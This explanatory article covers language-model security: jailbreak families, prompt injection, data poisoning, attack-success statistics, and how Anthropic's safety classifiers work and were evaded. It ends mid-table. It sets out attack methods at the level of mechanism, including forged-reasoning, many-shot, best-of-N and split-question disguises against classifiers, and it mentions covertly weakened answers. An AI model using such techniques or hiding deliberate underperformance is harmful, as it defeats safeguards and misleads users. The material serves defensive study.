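# Jailbreaks, data poisoning and other security gaps that hold back the deployment of language models

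## What the weaknesses are and who can exploit them

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting which word or word fragment is likely to come next and adding it to the passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way, and so do agents. In an agent, a company connects the model to tools such as a browser, an email account or a code runner, so that the text it produces can trigger actions.

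A user can word a request so that a language model gives help its developer trained it to refuse. A stranger can leave instructions on a web page that an agent later reads and follows. Someone can also plant text in a model's training data. MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* described all three weaknesses in April 2023 and found no good fix for any. Models are now far more capable and companies give them far more access, so the same weaknesses come up in arguments over whether AI can replace human workers.

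### One stream of text

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In a bank's customer assistant, for example, the sequence opens with the bank's own rules, known as the system prompt, followed by the customer's question and then any emails, web pages or documents the assistant has fetched. Developers usually put markers between these parts, but nothing in a standard model forces it to treat the text after one marker as a command and the text after another as material to work on. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

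His example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it, and the model may do so because the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's line reach it in the same form. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, showed in 2023 how little skill this takes. He added white text to his online biography asking Microsoft's Bing chatbot to include the word "cow". The chatbot later wrote a biography of him that said he had won several awards "but unfortunately none for his work with cows", MIT Technology Review reported.

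*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. SQL injection exploits a similar flaw, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. But the comparison is misleading about the fix. Programmers can send a database its commands and its data separately, and the database engine will then never run the data, whatever it contains. David C argues that language models have no equivalent and may never get one.

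The reason is that every token passes through the same mechanism wherever it came from, as *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) notes. This mechanism, called attention, lets each token draw on the others in the sequence. Training can still teach a model to weigh some parts of its input more heavily. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) looked for traces of this in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). It compared the model's internal representations of 300 instruction texts and 300 user texts at five depths. The statistical distance between the two groups was about 0.61 at the input and about 0.91 at layer 8, then fell steadily up to layer 31. So the model forms a partial distinction and loses some of it before the layers that determine the output. The exact distances deserve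 little weight, because this is one small model and the two sets of texts probably differed in style and subject as well as in origin.

Researchers are trying to build the missing boundary between instructions and data. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the numerical vectors that stand for data tokens, so that a word has a different vector when it appears as data. LLMON wraps each instruction and each piece of data in labelled blocks and trains the model to carry out only the instructions that an explicit call names. Both give the model a clearer signal of which text is which, but the model still learns how to use that signal from examples, and what it learns can fail on an input unlike them.

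### How developers make a model, and where attackers get in

Vassilev and colleagues describe the usual sequence for building and deploying a language model. In pretraining, developers collect trillions of tokens, much of them from the public internet, and adjust the model's parameters until it predicts the next token well. The resulting model has broad knowledge but no particular tendency to be helpful or safe. Developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of good answers. People also compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to score answers as those people would, and reinforcement learning trains the first model to produce answers that score highly. Refusal training also happens at this stage, when developers show the model dangerous requests and reward it for declining. From these examples, the model learns an estimate of where acceptable requests end, but *Governing Jailbreak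 Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that no model generalises perfectly from its examples. Finally, a company deploys the model with a system prompt and perhaps with documents and tools.

Outsiders may be able to interfere with each step of building and deploying a language model. Pretraining uses web pages that strangers write. Fine-tuning often relies on many human contributors, some of whom could be dishonest. A deployed model accepts requests from anyone with an account. Different organisations also tend to handle different steps, so a firm that builds a product on someone else's model inherits weaknesses it did not create and may be unable to inspect.

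### A catalogue of the weaknesses

An attacker's options depend mostly on what they control. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish control of some training data, the ability to send the model requests, control of documents or pages that the model will read, and control of the model's parameters. An attacker needs only a chat account to send requests, and a web page or an email address to plant text where an agent will read it. The table combines these distinctions with the attacker profiles in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026).

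| Weakness | Who attacks | At what stage | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The person talking to the model | Use | Answers or actions that the developer trained the model to refuse |
| Prompt injection | A third party who writes something the model will read | Use, above all by agents | Control over what the model tells its user or does with its tools |
| Data poisoning | Someone who can add or alter training data | Pretraining or fine-tuning | Lasting behaviour of the attacker's choosing, sometimes behind a hidden trigger |
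| Data leakage | A user or a third party with crafted requests | Use, though the data may date from training | Personal records, confidential documents, the system prompt |
| Tampered component | A supplier, or someone who alters a model file, plug-in or code library | Packaging and assembly | Hidden behaviour in the model, or control of the computer that runs it |
| Altered open weights | Anyone who downloads the model | After release | A capable model without its refusals, beyond the developer's control |

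Writers do not use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" consistently. Many count a user's own manipulative request as a "direct" prompt injection, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang allow that a jailbreak can be one goal of an injection. The difference that matters in practice is who the attacker is. The user carries out a jailbreak but is usually the victim of a prompt injection, and may only have asked for a summary of an email.

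Attackers can also combine these weaknesses. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe a case in which an attacker plants an instruction in a document store. A model retrieves the document, discloses its hidden rules, and then calls a tool that has more permissions than the job requires. The harm depends on the surrounding system. Text that makes a plain chatbot produce an embarrassing paragraph could make a model with write access to a database delete records.

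Practitioners rank prompt injection first in the latest list of risks for language-model applications, released in August by OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks. Leakage of sensitive information comes second, then "excessive agency", meaning that a system has more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs. Supply-chain risks and poisoning are fourth and fifth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The ranking leans heavily on expert judgement. Prompt injection would not make the top ten if only recorded incidents counted, reports Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard against injection, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if attackers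 had so far found easier ways to make money. Expert opinion and recorded incidents agree on leaked data.

### Security failures and ordinary errors

Misinformation is seventh on the OWASP list and includes mistakes that nobody provoked. Vassilev and colleagues leave such mistakes out of their taxonomy. This separation makes sense because ordinary errors turn up wherever the model happens to be weak, while attackers actively look for security failures.

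Suppose an assistant processes 10,000 invoices and sends one payment to the wrong account, for an accuracy of 99.99%. A clerk might make more mistakes. But if a fraudster works out what was odd about that one invoice, they can submit more with the same oddity, and the assistant will fail on nearly all of them. The accuracy figure was correct, but it didn't reflect this risk because it was an average over ordinary invoices. Security depends on the worst input an adversary can find with worthwhile effort, so a developer can improve average accuracy for years without making the system more secure.

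An average attack success rate across different settings can mislead a buyer about the risk in each one. Anthropic broke down its tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, by setting. VentureBeat reported that a prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards switched on.

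### Attack success rate and repeated tries

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines it for jailbreaks. An attacker turns a forbidden request into a prompt, the model answers, and a judge decides whether the attack succeeded. With one try per request, the rate is the proportion of requests on which the attack succeeds. With N tries, the attack counts as successful on a request if at least one try succeeds.

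The number of tries changes the picture a great deal. Let p be the chance that a single try succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p, and if the tries are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The attacker's chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Even if each attempt has only a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995^200). With 600 attempts, the chance is about 95%. A defence that cuts the per-attempt rate tenfold, to 0.05%, lowers the chance over 200 attempts to under 10%, but 2,000 attempts bring it back to about 63%. Software can make thousands of attempts in parallel. In a prompt injection, the attacker may not need to repeat anything, because each agent's visit to the planted page is a new attempt.

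The formula assumes that tries are independent and that each has the same chance of success, and real attacks depart from both assumptions. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan for a model of late 2025. Strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% and 99%. (The model is no longer current: by September 2026 Anthropic was describing Mythos 5.1 as its most robust yet on an outside benchmark of such attacks.)

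Much of a gap like this can come from averaging over requests that differ in how often attacks on them succeed. If half of all forbidden requests never succeed and the other half succeed 1% of the time, the average is again 0.5%, but 200 tries succeed on only about 43% of the requests, and no number of tries can succeed on more than half. Feng and colleagues model this variation by drawing each request's chance of success from a statistical distribution fitted to test results. For a large number of tries N, the success rate then approaches 1 − C × N^(−α), where C and α come from the fit, and α is small when many requests are close to immune. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 points for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries.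 Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

Attempts can also depend on each other in a way that helps the attacker. Someone who learns from each refusal makes the next try better than the last, and the formula then understates the danger. Some developers therefore test with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Anthropic, for example, has measured its browser agent against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each test environment. A service that suspends suspicious accounts reduces the danger by limiting n, the number of attempts.

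The measured success rate of a jailbreak depends heavily on how the answers are judged. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeatedly sent a model the same forbidden requests with the wording unchanged. The apparent success rate reached 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases. It fell to 50% when another language model assessed whether the answers were harmful, and to 42% in an informal review by hand.

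## Jailbreaks: why trained refusals can be bypassed

Refusal training can't include examples of every way to ask for something, and refusing is only one of several behaviours that training instils. Most jailbreaks exploit one or both of these facts.

### Two causes proposed in 2023

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, gave the two causes the names that researchers still use: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

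Objectives compete because developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but a user can make them conflict. In one test, Wei and colleagues told GPT-4 to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. That instruction is harmless in itself, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions. Once the model has written the phrase, a refusal becomes an unlikely continuation, because people who have just agreed to help seldom refuse in the next sentence. GPT-4 answered about 7 of 32 harmful requests this way, compared with about 2 when the researchers replaced the phrase with a plain greeting.

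Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does. GPT-4 had learned Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits, but its refusal training probably contained few harmful requests in that form. It answered about a third of the 32 requests when they were encoded in Base64. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a less capable model, was harder to jailbreak this way because it mostly failed to decode the requests.

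Combinations of techniques worked best, and one mixture of simple techniques succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4. For every request, at least one of 28 attacks worked on GPT-4 and at least one on Anthropic's Claude v1.3, although both models refused nearly all the same requests when asked plainly. Those models and success rates are long out of date. The explanation has held up better, but it is still partly conjecture. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their refusal training data, so Wei and colleagues could test the explanation only from the outside, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a hypothesis.

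### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A few words of agreement may matter so much because refusal training mainly affects the start of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave refusal-trained models and the pretrained models they came from the same harmful answers, then measured how far their predictions differed at each token. The differences were concentrated in the first few tokens, and the predictions were much closer further into the answer.

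Two experiments show how much a model's refusal depends on the first words of its answer. Qi and colleagues took the pretrained Llama 2 7B, which had no refusal training, and started its answers with a stock refusal phrase. The share of harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. They also gave refusal-trained models the first few tokens of a harmful answer. As they supplied more tokens, the rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50%.

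Ordinary training teaches a model to refuse at the start of an answer but not partway through. People who write example answers don't start helping with a crime and then refuse, so that pattern is missing from the training data. Reinforcement learning scores only answers the model produces. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never starts a harmful answer, so training has almost no chance to teach it to stop partway through one.

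Qi and colleagues therefore added training examples that begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, which made the models more robust against several common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did. Developers can also block the most direct attack, in which the user writes the beginning of the model's answer. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic's 4.6 models no longer let customers do this.

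### Recognising harm without refusing

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token it processes. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) used differences between average activations to find a single direction in activation space that controls refusal. Chat models stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers removed the component along this direction from the activations, and refused harmless requests when they added it.

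Only someone with access to the model's parameters can edit activations like this, but the finding also suggests that a successful prompt may not need to make a harmful request look harmless. Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose work *Minionese* (2026) reviews, found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the harmfulness signal remained. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found something similar in the middle of harmful answers. The researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and the activations at that point indicated the harm more clearly the longer the harmful answer had run.

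*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) showed that the single direction was a simplification. It compared 11 kinds of refusal and found distinct directions for them, although pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The separation of harm from refusal matters more for defence, because a model can contain the information needed to refuse and still answer. A monitor that reads activations could use that information.

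### Judging the speaker by style

Models also give some text more authority than other text. A system prompt should outrank a user's message, and a reasoning model (one that writes out private reasoning before it answers) relies heavily on that reasoning. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models tell these kinds of text apart by the role markers that developers put around them.

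The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell from a model's activations which role a token belonged to. Each training text appeared inside every kind of role marker, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers, not of the content. The researchers then ran the probes on an ordinary conversation. Passages written in the style of a model's private reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% with markers that labelled them as the user's words. The style was enough to produce the model's internal signal for reasoning, and a contrary marker did not cancel it.

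An attacker can therefore write a passage that sounds like the model's own reasoning and concludes that the request is allowed. Ye and colleagues tried this on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time. The forged reasoning succeeded over 80% of the time on three of the models and between 17% and 52% on the GPT-5 family, released in 2025. Absurd justifications worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% versus 63%). But when another model rephrased the forgeries, keeping the argument and dropping the characteristic style, success fell from 61% to 10%, which is good evidence that the attack works mostly because of the style.

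### The main families of jailbreak

Role-play prompts cast the model as a character who doesn't share its rules, so staying in character competes with refusing. In the 2023 tests, the best role-play prompt worked on 75% of requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude v1.3, which Anthropic seems to have trained against this approach. The training also made Claude refuse a harmless request put in the same way, and it didn't protect against the other attacks, which still broke Claude on every request. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) compares this pattern to whack-a-mole, with developers training against known attacks while attackers look for new ones.

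Disguised wording exploits mismatched generalisation. The attacker may translate a request, encode it, split it up or replace its revealing words with synonyms. A model may do worse work on a disguised request, which used to offer some protection, but that protection is shrinking. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured accuracy on five benchmarks with and without 28 jailbreaks. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4 to 15 percentage points on average. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning lost about 5 points or less on four of the benchmarks, but 24 on the fifth.

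Attackers can pursue a harmful aim gradually over a conversation, making each request look like a small step from the last. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) attributes the success of this approach partly to refusal training at the time, which included few long conversations. It is unclear how much the gradual approach adds today. *ADVERSA* (2026) ran 15 multi-turn attacks, five each on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Four succeeded, but three of those succeeded in the first round, before any escalation. The sample is too small to show more than that a well-chosen opening can be enough.

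In automated search, a program writes prompts, checks the replies and revises the prompts. This is hard when every failed attempt gets the same flat refusal, because the attacker can't tell how close each attempt came. In February 2026, UK AISI, the government institute that tests frontier models, published a method that gets around this by building a graded score from yes-or-no outcomes, as CNAS describes.

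Automated search can still jailbreak strong models, though it fails on most requests. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted an attempt as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Among the prompts that each model answered at all, automated search succeeded on 10.1% with Opus 4.8, 9.7% with Fable 5 and 12.1% with Fable 5.1. A single persuasive message succeeded less often, on 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5% respectively, and its success rate varied more between models.

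These rates do not rank the families, because researchers often test each attack with its own search settings. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that using the same requests and judge does not correct for one attack having had many more tries.

### More examples and more tries

Two results from 2024 describe how success grows with effort. In many-shot jailbreaking, the prompt contains a long invented dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, and the attacker's real question comes last. Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, found that five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0 but that 256 worked consistently. If P is the probability of the harmful answer and n the number of examples, then on average

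−log P = C × n^(−α) + K.

The left side is zero when the harmful answer is certain and grows as that answer becomes less likely. C sets how hard the attack is with few examples, α sets how quickly more examples help, and K is the curve's lower limit. When K is zero, the relation is a power law and appears as a straight line on logarithmic axes.

The same kind of curve describes how models learn harmless tasks from examples in a prompt. This is the main reason to think that many-shot jailbreaking uses a general ability to pick up patterns. Users want that ability, so the attack is awkward to remove. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had a higher α, so they needed fewer examples. Refusal training increased the number of examples an attacker needed but did not lower α. If α is 0.5 and K is zero, doubling C forces the attacker to use four times as many examples, and a model that accepts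 very long prompts has room for them. Screening and altering the prompt worked better, cutting the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one case, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024).

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the power law again in Llama 3.1 8B. Zaremba and colleagues tested two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, on arithmetic problems accompanied by many examples of a wrong answer that the attacker wanted. As the models spent more computation on reasoning, the attack usually succeeded less, in many cases almost never. For harmful requests, however, an automated attacker often found a wording for which answering did not clearly break the rules, and more reasoning did not reliably help. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) adds that extra reasoning helps most when the attack resembles the model's training data, so models that are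 already robust gain the most. Neither study gives a many-shot exponent for a current frontier model, so the 2024 values may not still hold.

Best-of-N jailbreaking is cruder. The attacker makes small random changes to a request, such as odd capitals or scrambled letters, and keeps trying until one version works. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested it on 159 harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of them when asked once in plain form, 41% within 100 altered tries and 78% within 10,000. A hundred tries per request broke half of them on GPT-4o, for $9. Luck plays a large part, since a prompt that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time. The attack success rate (ASR) after N tries roughly followed

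−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b),

where a and b depend on the model. When the ASR is close to 1, the left side is nearly the share of requests that have not yet failed, and the formula matches the one that Feng and colleagues derived from uneven difficulty. With an exponent of 0.3, for example, an attacker needs ten times as many tries to halve the share of requests still holding out.

Each further gain takes the attacker many more tries, which is somewhat reassuring. But the curve has no built-in stopping point, and a fixed power law may even understate the risk. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponent slowly rises with the number of tries, because nearly immune requests are rarer than Feng and colleagues' model assumes. If so, a forecast from a small test will understate what a persistent attacker can achieve. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low for the models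 that ended up with the highest attack success rates. Biroli's model predicted results at 10,000 tries from tests with up to 100, but it was tested only on open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems.

Newer defences stop most attacks that make simple random changes to a request, at least on small models. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that tells the model to assess a request before answering it. Within 100 tries, the original attack succeeded on at most 3% of requests. Repeated tries with a disguise that changed the form of the whole request succeeded on 67%, 22% and 15% of requests with three small open-weight models. At least one reply gave operational detail for only 24, 8 and 1 of the 100 requests, respectively.

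The same experiments show that a very high blocking rate can mislead. On one model, the self-assessment defence blocked 99.8% of individual tries and a separate safety classifier blocked 95.6%, yet 12 of 100 requests eventually got past the self-assessment and 10 got past the classifier. The self-assessment is generated text with some randomness, so each try gives the attacker another chance at a favourable verdict. Its roughly 20 failures in 10,000 tries were spread over 12 requests, while the classifier's roughly 440 were concentrated on 10.

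There is evidence that extra attempts help against stronger models, but less about exactly how the success rate rises with the number of attempts. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models, most of the attacker's gains came between 10 and 50 attempts. On two weaker models, going from 10 attempts to 20 added little, because the attacker had already broken most of what it could.

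### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, often with the same added text each time, while a narrow one works for only one or a few. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who works on safeguards at UK AISI, writes that universal jailbreaks let someone carry out a harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model.

Suppose an attacker needs 30 forbidden answers for a project and has to find a new jailbreak for each, at an average of 200 tries. That makes about 6,000 attempts, nearly all of them refused, which gives the company running the service many chances to notice and suspend the account. Failing to get even one of the answers can also stop the whole project. An attacker with a universal jailbreak only has to search once, and can then ask follow-up questions, correct mistakes and change plans. Best-of-N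 falls in between, because the method applies to any request but the search starts again for each one. Many-shot prompts may come closer to being universal. Anil and colleagues found that harmful examples on varied topics could get a model to answer requests on a topic missing from the examples, while examples from one narrow topic could not.

Narrow jailbreaks can still do serious harm if the attacker lacks only one piece of the knowledge they need. CNAS therefore proposes that governments consider, besides a jailbreak's universality, whether it keeps working in long conversations and agentic work, how dangerous the material it unlocks is, and how many people could reproduce it.

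### What an imperfect boundary implies

CNAS argues that all models are vulnerable in principle because a model only estimates the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests. Many boundaries fit the same training examples, and the learned one will differ somewhere from the one the developer intended. An attacker can look for those differences.

This is a strong reason to expect errors, given how many prompts are possible, and by December 2025 Davies's team had jailbroken every model it had tried to test. The argument even understates the problem in one respect, because it assumes that a correct boundary exists. Zaremba and colleagues found that human graders often disagreed about whether an answer broke the rules. A model that had learned such rules perfectly could still give harmful help with a request in the disputed area.

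But the argument shows only that errors exist, and an attacker still has to find one. If a fraction p of attempts succeed, the average search takes 1/p attempts. A defence that lowers p from one in a hundred to one in a million therefore makes the search 10,000 times as long, even though the model remains imperfect. A prompt that gets past the refusal but produces a vague or wrong answer also gains the attacker little. And the argument covers only the model, which a company can surround with classifiers, limits on attempts and account checks. *ContextualJailbreak* found that capping the number of attempts protected the stronger models considerably but the weaker ones very little.

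Wei and colleagues predicted in 2023 that making models larger would not by itself close the gaps, and Davies's evidence largely supports this. In a public attack competition that his team ran with the security firm Gray Swan, models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness. He attributes most of the improvement to deliberate investment by developers, who have spread it unevenly. His team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, where companies have concentrated their defences, and about ten minutes to jailbreak it for other kinds of harmful request.

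## Classifiers that screen requests and answers

Developers now use safety classifiers as well as refusal training to keep models from helping with biological weapons and, more recently, cyberattacks. These classifiers are separate AI systems that screen requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. Many jailbreaks exploit the conflict between the main model's training to be helpful and its training to refuse, but a classifier has only one task, so it has no such conflict to exploit. It still learns from examples, though, and can misclassify a request that is unlike them.

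### The path of a request

A classifier usually scores a request before the main model answers. If the score is above the developer's threshold, the main model does not respond. Otherwise the model starts writing, and a classifier keeps scoring the answer as it grows. This lets the developer show users the answer as it appears and still stop it partway through.

The system has to stop an answer as soon as the classifier flags it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a software error that released up to 128 more tokens after a flag, which made it seem that a tester had beaten the whole system.

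The company then decides what the user gets instead. Many systems refuse. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it passed flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Anthropic initially chose to make Fable 5 less effective on some requests related to building competing AI models, without telling the user. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to the announcement quoted by Willison (2026). The company backed down after AI researchers called the practice "secret sabotage", according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Telling users about a block weakens security because attackers also learn which attempts failed. But users who don't know about the block can't tell a deliberately weakened answer from the model's best work.

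Finally, Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and models of similar capability for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, so that it can look for new jailbreaks and for attacks spread over many requests. It can also investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, and retrain the classifiers on what it finds.

### Training a classifier from a list of rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are named for the "constitution" their training starts from, a plain-language list of what is allowed and what is forbidden. In an example from Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not. The allowed half of the list is needed because a classifier trained on questions about purifying restricted chemicals, with no harmless chemistry for contrast, could learn to block chemistry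 homework.

Sharma and colleagues turned the list into training data with the help of a language model that had no refusal training. The model wrote requests covering every category, then answers to them. Software translated and paraphrased these examples and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers also had a model invent new attacks, and added harmless requests collected from contractors. When a new danger appears, developers can revise the list and generate fresh examples without waiting for real attacks. (Anyone able to tamper with the examples could teach the classifier a blind spot, which would be a form of data poisoning.)

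A classifier that screens an answer while the model is still writing it is harder to train, because it has to judge an incomplete answer but its training labels describe complete ones. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained their output classifier to estimate, after every token, how likely the whole answer was to be harmful.

### The first version

The most quoted result from 2025 came from a prototype that Anthropic invited 405 people to attack. About 183 of them took an active part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype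 was too strict to sell, because it would also have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers and a much longer list of harmless content. They tested it on automatically generated attacks, including techniques missing from the classifiers' training data. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% against Claude with the classifiers. Refusals of real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Refusals rose more for chemistry questions. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

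The human attackers in the study had not targeted this version. In February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and invited the public to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak.

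Two conditions favoured the attackers. They could learn at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real criminal might have to try the chemistry to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal service it could have patched them. Even so, the demonstration shows better than the prototype what a usable system could withstand at the time.

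### The 2026 successor

The first version had separate classifiers for requests and answers, and attackers exploited this separation. Some scattered a forbidden question in harmless-looking pieces across a longer text. Others had the model answer in code words, so that the reply looked harmless to a classifier that could not see the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that such disguises can make the model's answers much worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on a test of graduate-level science, but 49% under one of these attacks and 32% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the quality of answers less.

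Their remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Human attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older design and 2 in 226,000 on the new one. But the exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the older pair of classifiers.

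To cut the cost, Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on the main model's activations, which the model has to compute anyway. The probe estimates the probability of harm as

p = σ(w · a + b),

where a is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. For one pair of open-weight models, the researchers estimated that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token and a small separate classifier about 8 billion.

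Harmful and harmless answers may open with the same words. Standard training would push the probe to rate that shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful, which would cause false alarms. The researchers instead gave most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful, so an innocent opening had little effect. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word could not trigger a block.

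In the finished system, the probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger exchange classifier. The final score is a weighted average, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. The two make different mistakes, so they perform better together than either does alone. The probe can be oversensitive without annoying users, because it only triggers a second check. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of the total for refusal. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

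People made about 198,000 attempts to break this system over an estimated 1,736 hours, and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. CNAS describes this as the first time Anthropic's method had held off every universal jailbreak, although the 2025 prototype had also managed it by refusing nearly half of ordinary traffic.

The evidence that the new design costs less is clearer than the evidence that it is more secure. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If discoveries are independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Paid volunteers may also miss attacks that specialists would find. On an intermediate version, the volunteers found no universal jailbreak, but expert attackers outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

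How much refusals fell also depends on the baseline. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design and tested it, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. Measured from that figure, the drop is about a third.

### The safety margin

A developer can make a classifier stricter or more lenient by moving its threshold, the score at which it blocks a request. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests it expects to be harmless, and calls this band the safety margin. The margin catches harmful requests that the classifier slightly underrates. It also protects against weak jailbreaks, because wording that lowers a request's score only a little lets through only requests near the threshold, which are probably harmless.

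Anthropic made the safety margin for Fable 5 much wider than for any earlier model. After US export controls led Anthropic to suspend the model in June 2026, the company added a classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging requests even more often.

Anthropic has published the four cybersecurity categories that Fable 5's classifiers are meant to separate. "Dual use" means attackers and defenders need the same help.

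| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data | Block |
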